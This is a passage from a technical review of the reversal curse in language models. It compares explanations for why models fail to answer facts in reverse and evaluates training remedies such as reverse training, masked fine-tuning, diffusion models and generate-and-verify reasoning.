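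Widening the vectors from 768 to 1,280 dimensions, which should leave more room to keep entities apart, helped only a little. Using a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to any input, helped far more. It gives each name something close to its own slot. The improvement didn't come from having more parameters, because a recognition module made of two wide ordinary layers had nearly as many (61.1 million against 61.4 million). But adding a memory layer to a standard transformer did not produce reversal. Wang and Sun take this to mean that inconsistency is the main obstacle and that separating the entities helps only once the inconsistency is gone.

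They also used the design for arithmetic. Given "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", a model that stores facts in its parameters has to attach the value 8 to Z, which it has seen only at the end of a sum. The JEPA model with a memory layer reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718 on such problems, and standard transformers failed. On chains of sums hidden among 400 to 6,500 facts, it also did better than the general-purpose models o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts. Those two models are no longer current, and the JEPA model was trained specifically for this kind of problem.

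The evidence for inconsistency is indirect. The JEPA design changed both the training objective and the representation, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more. The model also has an easier task than a language model, since it ranks a complete list of entities instead of writing a name. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solution depends on knowing in advance where in the network each entity's vector forms, and that the memory layer would hinder learning if one entity had several names.

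Wang and Sun's results are evidence against the idea that extra depth or width alone will remove the curse. But they used small networks trained from scratch on artificial facts, while a pretrained model is trained on text that uses the same name in many different contexts. That variety might produce more consistent representations, although Wang and Sun doubt that even abundant data would be enough.

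### Recall that starts from names

In the multiple-choice tests in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models did no better than guessing on facts they had learned with the description before the name. This suggests that a model recalls facts by starting from a name. Because the order of the training text matters so much, the tests left out the group of celebrities that Berglund and colleagues had presented in both orders.

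They repeated the test on two models with 70 billion parameters, which allows a comparison across sizes in model families newer than GPT-3. The scores below are for questions that gave a description and asked for the name, about people whose names came first in training.

| Model | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B | 0.3% | 64.8% |
| Llama-2, 13B | 2.2% | 70.3% |
| Llama-2, 70B | 0.0% | 66.1% |
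| Llama-3, 8B | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3, 70B | 3.3% | 65.7% |

A model with about ten times as many parameters did no better in either format. The experimenters trained the 70-billion-parameter models with the smaller models' settings, so better settings might have raised the larger models' scores. The small successes on open questions may not be real, because the scoring gave credit for each word that matched the right answer.

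If models do start from names, names should influence their choice of option more than descriptions do. The experimenters estimated this influence by multiplying each attention weight by the sensitivity of the loss to it. In the middle and later layers of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, names clearly had more influence, including in questions about real celebrities. When chat models without the extra training had to write down a relevant fact about a real celebrity before choosing, the subject of that fact was a name in 91% to nearly 100% of cases.

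This pattern may come from pretraining text. In a sample of about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, the name was the subject in 76.9% of the valid ones. Name length doesn't seem to be the reason, since the pattern remained when the experimenters used longer names, averaging about 22 tokens against 19 for the descriptions. The pattern also appeared with invented books, where titles took the place of names.

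The recall-bias explanation depends on models storing facts in one direction. Starting from a name is a problem only if the name does not lead to the description, which the reversal curse predicts for facts learned with the description first. Recall bias is therefore better seen as an account of which one-way link a model tries to use than as a separate cause of the curse. It also supports the objection that the reverse multiple-choice results of Calderon and colleagues can be explained without two-way associations.

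Multiple-choice scores on description-first facts stayed near chance even when training increased from three passes through the data to twenty. Adding practice questions about a different set of people improved answers about those people but not about anyone else.

The experimenters also tried a blank-filling objective, which trains the model to predict names. On open questions that asked for the names of people in the name-first group, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 92.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and from 2.2% to 87.9% for the 13-billion-parameter version. For people whose descriptions had come first, multiple-choice scores stayed between about 25% and 33%.

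The experimenters suggest that the bias toward names survived the new training, but there may be a simpler explanation. When asked for the descriptions of those same people, the retrained models scored only 5.3% and 25.7%, so they still lacked the link from name to description for most of them. Starting from the names in the options would not have helped in those cases.

### Learning how to look up a fact

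A model can also fail to produce a fact because the question has an unfamiliar form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated this failure from a failure to learn the fact. They trained two copies of Pythia, an openly available model with 410 million parameters, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. They gave one copy only statements such as "The capital of A is B." They gave the other the same facts in five forms, including a question and the label "Capital of A:" followed by the answer.

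Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new countries, written only as statements. They completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% and 99.7% of the time. The researchers then asked for the capital as a list item, "- Capital of X:", a form that neither copy had seen. The copy trained earlier on statements alone scored 0.0%, and the copy trained earlier on five forms scored 97.7%.

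The first copy clearly had the facts, but its score on the list form stayed at zero even after four times as much training on them. Earlier practice with the wrong capitals raised the score to 63.9%, so the practice didn't have to involve true facts. Practice with currencies raised it to 90.0%. The model carried over a way of looking things up, which it could learn before it was trained on the facts.

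Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the internal vector at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. Replacing this vector in the failing request with one from a successful request raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. A vector from a request about another country worked nearly as well. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect.

Larger models did slightly better. After training only on statements, Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters scored 4.0% on the list form. But Qwen-2.5, at nearly the same size, scored 60.3%, so pretraining seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Jang and colleagues tested no models above about 1.5 billion parameters and caution that the effect could differ in larger ones.

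All of these requests name the country and ask for the capital, so they change the phrasing of a forward question but not its direction. They do show that a model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact. If reverse questions were just another unfamiliar form, practice at reversing some facts should make the rest available.

Most of the evidence is against this. In the phrasing experiment, showing 1% of the new facts in the five forms raised accuracy on the list form for other facts from zero to 12.2%, and showing 20% raised it to 74.4%. Allen-Zhu and Li gave their models reverse questions about 50,000 people, but accuracy on reverse questions about everyone else stayed near zero. The results probably differ because of what the model can look up. In a forward question, the country's name already leads to the capital, and the model needs only the right cue at the end of the prompt.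 A reverse question starts from the capital, which may not lead to the country.

Wang and Sun's single-symbol entities are an exception, because practice at reversal did carry over to new facts. This suggests that practice can help once a network represents an entity the same way in both roles. Nobody seems to have tried changing the context state to recover an answer to a reverse question, which would test more directly whether the model lacks the fact or the cue to retrieve it.

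The table compares the explanations' predictions about multiple-choice questions, model size and names as prediction targets. Some of these predictions are inferences from an explanation, not claims its proponents made.

| Explanation | Reverse multiple-choice questions | Larger models | Names trained as outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way entries | Models succeed if they can check each option forward. Results in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* agree. | More facts, but no better at reversing them. Edits at 1.5 to 13 billion parameters agree. | Helps only if the model predicts the name from its description. Coda-Forno and colleagues found 0% reversal when names were never targets. |
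| Binding | No clear prediction; untested. | Depth hurts and width helps a little. Wang and Sun confirmed this for their JEPA model, but only in small networks. | Not enough while representations are inconsistent. The 0.0% score with two-token names agrees. |
| Recall from names | Models succeed only if the name came first in training. Tests from 7 to 70 billion parameters agree. | No change while models keep starting from names. Tests up to 70 billion parameters agree. | No help with multiple choice on description-first facts. Tested, but the missing link from name to description could also explain the result. |
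| Practice at lookup | Depends on practice with the format. Practice questions about other people did not help with description-first facts. | Depends on pretraining more than size. Jang and colleagues tested phrasing only, up to about 1.5 billion parameters. | No clear prediction; untested for reversal. |

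## Training remedies

Researchers have raised reverse accuracy from zero to above 90% in some tests by changing what a model trains on or what it has to predict. Whether this cures the reversal curse depends on how "cure" is defined. In a trained reversal, the model can name the director of "A Journey Through Time" because training made it predict "Daphne Barrington" from the film, which makes the reverse question close to a forward one. In an inferred reversal, the model has seen the fact only with the name first and still works out the answer.

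A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its products may need only trained reversals. Inferred reversals are better evidence of generalization, because the model must apply what it learned from the remedy to facts the remedy did not include. Researchers can test for inferred reversals by applying the remedy, teaching the model new facts in one order by ordinary training, and then asking about those facts in reverse. Few papers report such a test, but readers can usually tell from the training data which kind of reversal a remedy could have produced.

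### Reverse training

Golovneva and colleagues train a model on every text twice, once as written and once backward. The model still reads from left to right, so the backward copy trains it to predict the beginning of a sentence from the end. They try four ways of reversing a text, which the table applies to a shortened version of their example. The second row shows the result if the model splits "Syracuse" and "Pfeiffer" into two tokens each, and the slashes in the last row stand for a special marker between segments.

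| Reversal | Text |
|---|---|
| None | Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Token | iffer Pfe Lee Mary to, York New, cuse Syra in born was Cruise |
| Word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to, York New, Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Entity-preserving | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to, Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise |
| Random-segment | to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / Syracuse, New York, / born in / Cruise was |

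All four reversal methods put the mother's name before the son's, so the model is trained to predict "Cruise" from "Pfeiffer". They differ in how much of the normal word order they keep. Entity-preserving reversal needs a separate program to find the names. Random-segment reversal doesn't, because it cuts the text into pieces of random length, up to a set maximum, and makes new cuts on every pass.

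Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters on the invented celebrities. The scores below are for reverse questions, with segments of up to 25 tokens.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | Ordinary | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 1.4B | Entity-preserving | 85.0% | 5.7% |
| 1.4B | Random-segment | 96.3% | 70.7% |
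| 7B | Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 7B | Entity-preserving | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| 7B | Random-segment | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Token and word reversal, tested only at 1.4 billion parameters, gained at most 2 to 3 points. Entity-preserving reversal keeps names intact but scrambles descriptions, which would explain why it helps with names but not descriptions. Segment length matters for the same reason. With segments of at most five tokens, the smaller model gave 52.3% of the names but only 10.7% of the descriptions.

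In their tests on invented biographies, the models almost always recalled names in the word order used in the reversed training text. After word reversal, which puts a person's surname first, a model given all six attributes could supply the surname 99.3% of the time and the full name 0.0% of the time. After entity-preserving reversal, it could supply the full name 99.0% of the time but the surname alone only 0.3%. No method let the model find a person from a birth date alone. In a backward biography, the name comes after all the other attributes, so the model learns to predict it from the whole set rather than from any one of them.

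Golovneva and colleagues ran a control experiment that comes close to a direct test for inferred reversals. They pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text in both directions, then fine-tuned it on the celebrities in the ordinary way. It gave the right name for 0.0% of the reverse questions and the right description for 0.3%, so pretraining on backward text had not taught it to reverse a new fact. Most of the backward text used word reversal, with only 5% preserving the names, and a better mixture might have worked better. Training may also have done little to make the model connect the two kinds of text. The researchers describe the backward text as a second language, and a model can predict each language well without translating between them.

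Reverse pretraining helped with facts in the pretraining text. When asked to name the celebrity child of a given parent, the reverse-trained model answered correctly at least once in ten tries on 10.4% of the questions, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary model trained with the same compute. Both scores are low, partly because the models are small.

Half of the training in the random-segment method uses backward text. On nine standard benchmarks, the model trained this way averaged 48.8%. An ordinary model trained with the same compute, and so on twice as much distinct text, averaged 49.4%. A third model, trained only forward on the same text as the random-segment model and with half its compute, averaged 47.5%. Adding backward training therefore seems worthwhile for a developer who is running out of text, but slightly wasteful otherwise.

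The large gains from fine-tuning may not be robust. *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) used entity-preserving reversal as a baseline for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On questions that gave a celebrity's description and asked for the name, the models scored only 8% to 13%. Qwen-2.5, with 7 billion parameters, scored 9.2% on these reverse questions, although its 90.2% on the forward questions shows that it had learned the facts. The two studies used different models and questions, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

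### Reversals written by a model

A model can usually reverse a fact given in its prompt, even if it cannot reverse facts it learned in training. Lampinen and colleagues use this ability to make new training data. They give a model the facts in context, have it write down what follows from them, then fine-tune on both the original data and the new statements.

They did this in two ways. The local method gives the model one sentence at a time, with worked examples such as rewriting "trillips are taller than zax" as "zax are shorter than trillips". The global method puts the whole training set in the prompt, followed by one document, and asks the model for all the consequences of that document given the rest.

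This augmentation raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on the invented celebrities from near zero to about the almost perfect level it reached with all the facts in its prompt. It also helped with the nonsense comparisons. On the dataset of invented animal and object categories, the augmented model often did better than one that had the articles in its prompt, and it improved even on reworded forward questions. It still had trouble with categories about which the training data contained only one fact.

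In this procedure, the model makes the inference in the prompt, while it is writing the new data. The fine-tuned model then learns a sentence that puts the film before Barrington as it would learn any other sentence. It can give the reversals because it was trained on them, and Chaudhry and colleagues later found that augmenting one set of facts did not help with a second set. The procedure is still attractive as a way of getting facts into a model, because no person has to write the reversals.

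Paraphrases added to the training data help much more with backward questions when they change the order of the facts, as a test by Pan and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned models on 94 Wikipedia articles about events of 2025 and scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 scored 28.2% on backward questions after training on the articles alone. Adding ten paraphrases of each article raised the score to 39.6% when they kept the order of the information and to 62.8% when they rearranged it. On forward questions, the two kinds of paraphrase did about equally well.

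Local augmentation takes about the same amount of compute per sentence regardless of dataset size. The global method takes more because the system has to read every document alongside all the others. For the 2,200 articles about invented categories, that would mean 4.8 million article readings unless the system could reuse its computation for the shared part of the prompt. A full pretraining dataset would not fit in a prompt, so a developer would have to process it in small groups and would miss connections between documents in different groups.

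### The identity bridge

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* proposes a remedy that aims to get a model to reverse facts without training it on the reversed versions. In its simplest form, the remedy adds statements that are true by definition, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". These contain no information about who is married to whom, so it is surprising that they could help.

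The explanation depends on the nuclear norm, which gradient descent tends to minimize in this one-layer model. It is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A stripped-down case with one couple shows the effect. Let the rows of a matrix stand for the name in the question (Alice, then Bob) and the columns for the name in the answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a link of strength 1 from Alice to Bob. The link from Bob to Alice, *x*, is free to take any value:

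W = [ 0 1 ; *x* 0 ], with nuclear norm 1 + |*x*|

This is smallest when *x* = 0, so the model learns no reverse link. The identity statements add links of strength 1 from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob:

W = [ 1 1 ; *x* 1 ], with nuclear norm √(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|)

The norm is about 2.24 at *x* = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1. Filling in the reverse link now gives a simpler matrix, with two identical rows. The choice between the two names then has to depend on the relation in the question, since "wife" should lead to Alice and "name" to Bob.

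The theorem covers two or more couples and shows that the right answer to each reverse question gets a higher score than every wrong one. It assumes that "husband" and "wife" have opposite vectors, that the vector for the identity relation is zero, and that the model always attends equally to the name and the relation.

The simple form failed on a real language model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2, with 1 billion parameters, on 100 couples made by pairing real first names at random. With "The name of Alice is Alice" and similar statements in the data, it never learned the reversals. Asked for Bob's wife, it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time, because it had learned to copy the name in the question. A longer form of the bridge worked much better:

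| Use | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training, six copies | The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob |
| Training | The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice |
| Training | The name of Bob is? | Bob |
| Test | The wife of Bob is? | Alice |

"Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a property, since the name of each is Bob. The training data also includes the fact that Alice's husband has a wife called Alice, and the model can generalize this to Bob. Similarly, a model that learns that John lives in Japan and speaks Japanese might infer that Mike, who lives in Japan, also speaks Japanese.

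With this data, the model answered about 50% of the reverse questions correctly, both for couples and for parents and children. Without the bridge it answered none, and picking one of the 100 names at random would score 1%. But accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but about 10% when they were three tokens long. It also depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters toward zero during training. Accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The main experiments used the best of these settings, so the 50% figure may be somewhat high.

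This result falls between a trained reversal and a strict one. No training example had Bob's name in the question and Alice's in the answer, but every couple in the test had its own bridge sentences, one of which already joined the word "wife" to the answer "Alice". A more telling test would be to train a model on bridges for some couples and see whether it can reverse the marriage of a couple without any, as it should if it has learned a general rule. The method also requires someone to know the inverse of each relation, and it uses eight training examples per fact.

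### Filling in blanks

The other main approach changes what the model has to predict. GLM, a family of language models, can train by filling in a missing stretch of text from the words on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* fine-tuned two GLM models this way on the facts about invented celebrities. On the reverse questions, the model with 2 billion parameters gave the right name 88% of the time, and the one with 10 billion did so 74% of the time. When the same two models were trained on the same facts by predicting the next token, both scored 0%, as did Llama with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training objective must explain the large gap between the GLM results, because the facts and starting models were the same.

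The researchers then adapted Llama to train in a similar way. Their method lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. It hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to restore them. About half of the training steps still use ordinary next-token prediction, so that the model keeps its ability to generate text. When answering questions, the model reads only from left to right. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 68.3% at 7 billion parameters and 71.7% at 13 billion.

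The method didn't work for celebrities whose descriptions had come first. It raised the probability of the right description, but the model still rarely produced it. The researchers suspect that the model learned in pretraining that many descriptions fit the same person, so it doesn't strongly favor any one of them.

The remedy did not hurt ordinary performance on the one task tested in both directions. Trained this way on grade-school math problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% of new ones, compared with 38.2% after ordinary training. On problems that gave the answer and asked for a missing number in the question, it improved from 5.3% to 6.5%. The training that helped with the celebrities therefore helped only slightly with working backward more generally.

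Pan and colleagues got a similar effect without changing how the model reads. Their method, masked fine-tuning, gives the model a prompt containing a passage with random words hidden, then trains it to write out the complete passage. The table shows the backward scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 trained without paraphrases.

| Facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
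| Celebrities, name from description | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| Celebrities, description from name | 2.7% | 92.3% |
| Invented biographies | 0.2% | 59.8% |
| Wikipedia articles on 2025 events | 28.2% | 93.0% |

These scores are based on matching words and come from the best point in each training run, so they aren't directly comparable with the exact-match scores above. Still, the gains are far too large for the scoring to explain. The forward score on the biographies also rose, from 12.1% to 97.1%, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on a single version of a text is a poor way to teach a model what the text says. A version of the method for math solutions also beat ordinary fine-tuning on two datasets. The main drawback is that training examples are longer, since each contains the passage twice.

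Whenever the name is hidden and the description is visible, the model has to predict the name from the description. Its later success therefore comes mostly from having been trained to make this reversal. The model still has to handle a change in position, because the blank came before the description in training and the answer comes after it in the test. Research on masked diffusion models helps explain how a model does this.

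### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in blanks over several steps, in any order. It is trained on texts with a random share of the tokens hidden, which it has to restore. Jeon and colleagues compared two such models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), with the autoregressive models whose parent-and-child scores were so low. They trained each model on facts in only one direction.

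| Training facts | LLaDA, forward | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, forward | Dream, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 76.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Child to parent | 87.7% | 43.7% | 83.0% | 54.0% |
| T-REx (entities, relations and descriptions) | 92.3% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 35.0% |

On T-REx, none of the three autoregressive models scored above 2.8% on reversed questions. The diffusion models did much better, but they still lost a good part of the accuracy they had on forward questions.

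People often credit this advantage to training with blanks, but Jeon and colleagues point out that this is only half an explanation. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to fill the blank in "[blank] is B". The reverse question is "B is [blank]", and nothing about the objective guarantees that learning one helps with the other. In a one-layer model, they show that the two share a parameter. The score for A in the blank is

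score(A) = Σ αₖ Y(k → A)

where the sum runs over the tokens in the text, *αₖ* is the attention that the blank pays to token *k*, and Y(k → A) is how strongly that token supports the answer A. Training on "[blank] is B" raises Y(B → A). Most current models use position encodings that affect only the attention weights, so Y(B → A) is the same number wherever B appears. The reverse question can use it as long as the blank pays enough attention to B in its new place. Ordinary left-to-right training on the same sentence raises Y(A → B) and leaves Y(B → A) alone.

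If this is right, changing how the model encodes position should change how well it reverses. Jeon and colleagues tried three encodings in a one-layer model, on sequences of ten tokens. Learned absolute positions, which mix a token's position into what it contributes, gave a reverse accuracy of 11.5%. RoPE, which rotates vectors according to distance and is common in large models, gave 43.1%. ALiBi, which only adds a distance adjustment to the attention score, gave 99.8%. All three scored above 98% in the forward direction. These results support the explanation well, at least in a small network. The theory predicts which way a training step pushes the reverse answer, but not the model's final accuracy, and it does not explain how a model learns that "child" is the inverse of "parent".

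The advantage also seems to depend heavily on the details of training. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA on sentences of the form "A's parent is B" and then on questions about the same facts. The model correctly answered 92.0% of questions such as "Who is A's parent?" but only 46.7% of those such as "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% of those such as "Whose parent is B?" Some of the drop comes from wording, since the model scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which keeps the trained direction. But on companies and their chief executives, it scored 83.7% forward and less than 0.4% in reverse.

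The second stage of training may be partly responsible. It ran for fifty passes through the questions and hid only the answers, which were always the second item of each fact. A diffusion model trained that way gets intensive practice in one direction, much like an autoregressive model. As a remedy, *DiffER* hides whole names at once, adds reversed versions of 200 facts, and adds 200 examples that ask for the inverse relation. This raised the score on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7% to 49.8%, and the company scores to just under 3%. The three-point gain is not evidence that the model learned a rule, because the remedy supplied reversals for about 13% of the parent-and-child pairs.

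Diffusion models may also be useful when training data is scarce. Earlier comparisons had suggested that they need up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to predict text equally well, but *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that they overtake autoregressive models when data is limited and there is enough compute to train on it repeatedly. Diffusion models could reuse the same data up to 100 times with almost the benefit of fresh text, compared with about four times for autoregressive models in earlier research.

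*Efficient-DLM* (2025) converts pretrained autoregressive models into faster diffusion models while keeping much of their accuracy, but this conversion might not bring the full benefit for reversal. Dream also began as an autoregressive model, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that it may retain some left-to-right bias. *Efficient-DLM* also applies attention in blocks of text. If a model handles the blocks strictly in order, it never has to predict a name in an early block from a description in a later one.

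### Separate entries for the two directions

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether these methods work because they make A a prediction target. They used BERT-style masked training and the masked fine-tuning of Pan and colleagues on four sets of facts, and both methods produced reversals on all four. They then repeated the training without ever masking A. The table gives the results for the three sets where this was possible.

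| Facts | BERT-style training | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-symbol facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The same dependence appears in the forward direction. When training hid A and the relation but never B, the BERT-style model did not learn to produce B, despite seeing it in every example, and could not answer even the forward question.

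The three-symbol facts also show that it isn't enough for A to be a target in other facts. That dataset has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and all but 200 of its 20,000 facts were trained in both directions, so each A in the test would have been the answer to nearly twenty other reverse questions. Ordinary next-token training still failed. Wang and Sun's single-symbol networks succeeded with more entities, which may explain the difference.

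After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the successful models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", so they had learned more than that A and B belong together. This suggests that a remedy need not make a model reverse statements indiscriminately.

Even so, the comparison of feed-forward states by Coda-Forno and colleagues suggested that these models keep a fact and its reversal as separate entries. They measured how far apart two states were by the cosine distance:

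distance = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂)

By this measure, after masked fine-tuning, facts about the same subject were closer together than a fact and its reversal.

The states of a fact and its reversal could be far apart and still be linked by a fixed operation that reverses any fact. If the model used such an operation, the difference between the two states should show a recognizable pattern, but the researchers' linear classifier found none.

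The identity bridge tests this account. It makes Alice a prediction target, which fits the finding that A has to be one, but only in questions that already contain her name. The masked fine-tuning experiment included a similar case, in which A was never hidden. The model still had to write A as part of the complete passage, but it could copy A from the prompt, and it learned no reversals. The plain bridge, "The name of Alice is Alice", also allows copying, and it failed on the pretrained model too.

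The longer bridge also allows copying, yet it reached 50%. It adds a question about "the wife of Alice's husband", which describes Bob without naming him and asks for Alice. This arguably gives the model practice in predicting Alice from Bob under another description, but the model still had to carry the answer over from the description to the name. A model therefore doesn't always need training on the exact reverse question, although it may need something close to it for every fact.

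A reversal that is stored separately could still have been inferred. In the matrix for Alice and Bob, the reverse link *x* is a different number from the forward link, and no training example sets it directly. Gradient descent fills it in because of the links around it. So finding two entries in a model doesn't show where the second one came from. The experiments that never hid A show that in masked training it came from predicting A. Running the same measurements on a model trained with the longer bridge would show whether an inferred reversal is stored differently.

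### Cost and model size

The remedies vary widely in price, and researchers have tried nearly all of them only on fairly small models.

| Remedy | Largest model tested | Main cost | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse training | 7B in fine-tuning, 1.4B in pretraining | Every text read twice | Slightly worse for the same compute, better for the same text |
| Reversals written by a model | Gemini 1.5 Flash, size undisclosed | Generating new text from the data | Better on reworded forward questions |
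| Identity bridge | 1B | Eight examples per fact, and a known inverse relation | Unknown |
| Bidirectional fine-tuning | 13B | Modified attention, with about half the steps spent on blanks | Unchanged on math problems |
| Masked fine-tuning | 8B | Each passage appears twice | Better on forward questions and math |
| Masked diffusion | 8B | More compute when text is plentiful | LLaDA is comparable to Llama-3.1 of the same size |

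Remedies tried at two model sizes have helped the larger model little or no more than the smaller one. Random-segment reversal brought the 1.4-billion-parameter model to 96.3% and the 7-billion-parameter model to 99.0%. GLM did worse at 10 billion parameters than at 2 billion. With masked fine-tuning, Llama reached 93.2% on the celebrities' names at 3 billion parameters and 94.9% at 8 billion, but on the biographies the smaller model scored 73.8% and the larger one 59.8%.

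These comparisons mostly concern reversals seen in training, which even small models can learn, so size has little room to help. A larger model might still benefit more from the same remedy when it has to infer reversals. The most directly relevant experiment is reverse pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, which Golovneva and colleagues ran only at 1.4 billion parameters.

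## Reasoning before answering

The training remedies all change what a model learns. Another approach is to leave its knowledge unchanged and have it work out the reversal when asked. Many current models can generate text, called thinking, before they answer. If a model could recall "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" while thinking, the sentence would be in context, where models reverse statements easily. But to recall that sentence, the model normally needs Barrington's name, which is the answer to the question.

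### Teaching Gemini to think about new facts

Chaudhry and colleagues tested this approach on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first fine-tuned the model on facts about 120 of the invented celebrities. For 30 people the facts came in both orders, for 60 only with the name first, and for 30 only with the description first. They also added 120 examples that asked for a random name from the list without giving a description, so that the model would practice producing the names.

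Chaudhry and colleagues next trained the model to think through such questions. They gave a separate Gemini model the correct answers and had it write sample thinking for fewer than five of the celebrities. They discarded any sample that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. The reverse questions in this stage covered 30 of the 60 people whose names had always come first, and the other 30 were used for the test.

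Plain fine-tuning failed on the test questions, even with 16 attempts at each. The thinking model did better, and extra attempts helped it, but its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low. Gemini did much better than this when it had all the training facts in its prompt.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Chaudhry and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning without thinking on the celebrities, so the extra training alone could explain the gain. This seems unlikely, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on reverse questions about 50,000 people and still failed on everyone else. Second, during reinforcement learning, the model could mention the test celebrities while thinking about a question on someone else, and a correct answer would then reward it for recalling them. Chaudhry and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the single-attempt score was close to the score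 for strict reversals in another experiment, where they prevented such leaks.

That experiment used the simplified dataset of 350 invented categories. Here the researchers did give the other models reinforcement learning without thinking, which makes the comparison fairer. Thinking helped most when the model could reach the answer by combining several facts. On questions that required two facts, such as inferring that dogs are warm-blooded because dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, the thinking model did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. Thinking also greatly improved reversals that other facts supported. Strict reversals improved much less, since there was no chain of forward facts to follow.

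The researchers also fine-tuned the model on documents about a second set of categories, with new names and some different properties, but did not use augmentation or reinforcement learning on that set. Augmenting the first set did not improve results on the second beyond plain fine-tuning, while thinking worked about as well on both. On strict reversals, augmentation outperformed thinking on the first set, probably because the augmented data contained the exact statements tested. On the second set, thinking outperformed augmentation but still did much worse than the model with the documents in its prompt.

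The model therefore inferred the reversals on the second set, which is not true of most reversals that the training remedies produced. However, it seems to have carried over a way of searching its memory.

### A search through names

Chaudhry and colleagues published the reasoning a model produced before one correct answer. The model had to name a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It starts with Cassidy Hammond, writes that Hammond designed a floating city, and rejects the name. It then tries Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and Maxwell Alderwood, a mystery writer. After 22 wrong names, it reaches Dominic Mullins, writes that he swam with the Kraken, and matches him to the description in the question.

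Every recall in this process runs forward, from a name to a description, so the model never recalls Mullins directly from the Kraken. Similarly, a person can find the owner of a phone number by reading through a phone book sorted by name, even though the book has no index of numbers. Chaudhry and colleagues call the model's method generate-and-verify. It carries out the candidate-by-candidate calculation that Bayes' rule allows.

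The paper says that the model stops when it finds a match, but in the published example it goes on to consider five new names and return to three old ones before answering. The instructions for the sample reasoning encouraged some such extra checking. They also restricted the teacher model to recalling a fact only when it was thinking about that fact's subject, which imitates a one-way memory. The example therefore shows that a model can learn to search this way, but not that it would have found the method by itself.

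The forward recall is also unreliable. The model's output lists both Maxwell Alderwood and Anneliese Worley as the writer of the "Celestial Detective" series, and both Carter Graystone and Cora Bellingham as the person who unearthed the ancient city of Zanaris. Each description in the dataset belongs to one person, so at least one name in each pair must be wrong. These mistakes did not affect the answer because none of the four was a diver. However, the model could have missed the right answer if it had made a mistake about Mullins, or produced a wrong one if it had attributed the Kraken swim to someone else.

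### What the search costs

If *N* names are equally likely and the model makes *k* independent guesses, the chance that the right name comes up at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ᵏ

A model that guesses at random from 120 names, with repeats allowed, has about a 15% chance of finding the right one in 20 guesses and needs 83 guesses for an even chance. If it never repeated a name, it would have a 17% chance with 20 guesses and an even chance with 60. In the published example, however, the model went back to four rejected names before it reached Mullins. Even a random search without repeats would find the right name among the first 23 only 19% of the time, so this example was probably luckier than most.

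The same formula suggests why extra attempts help. Sixteen attempts with 20 guesses each make 320 guesses, which have about a 93% chance of including the right name. But the model also has to recognize it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the model accepts 2% of the wrong names it considers and stops when it accepts one. It would then get past 22 wrong names only 64% of the time.

The model uses about twenty words on each new name, so checking all 120 would take about 2,400 words. With a reverse link, it could answer the question immediately. If the list had a million names, 20 guesses would include the right one about once in 50,000 tries.

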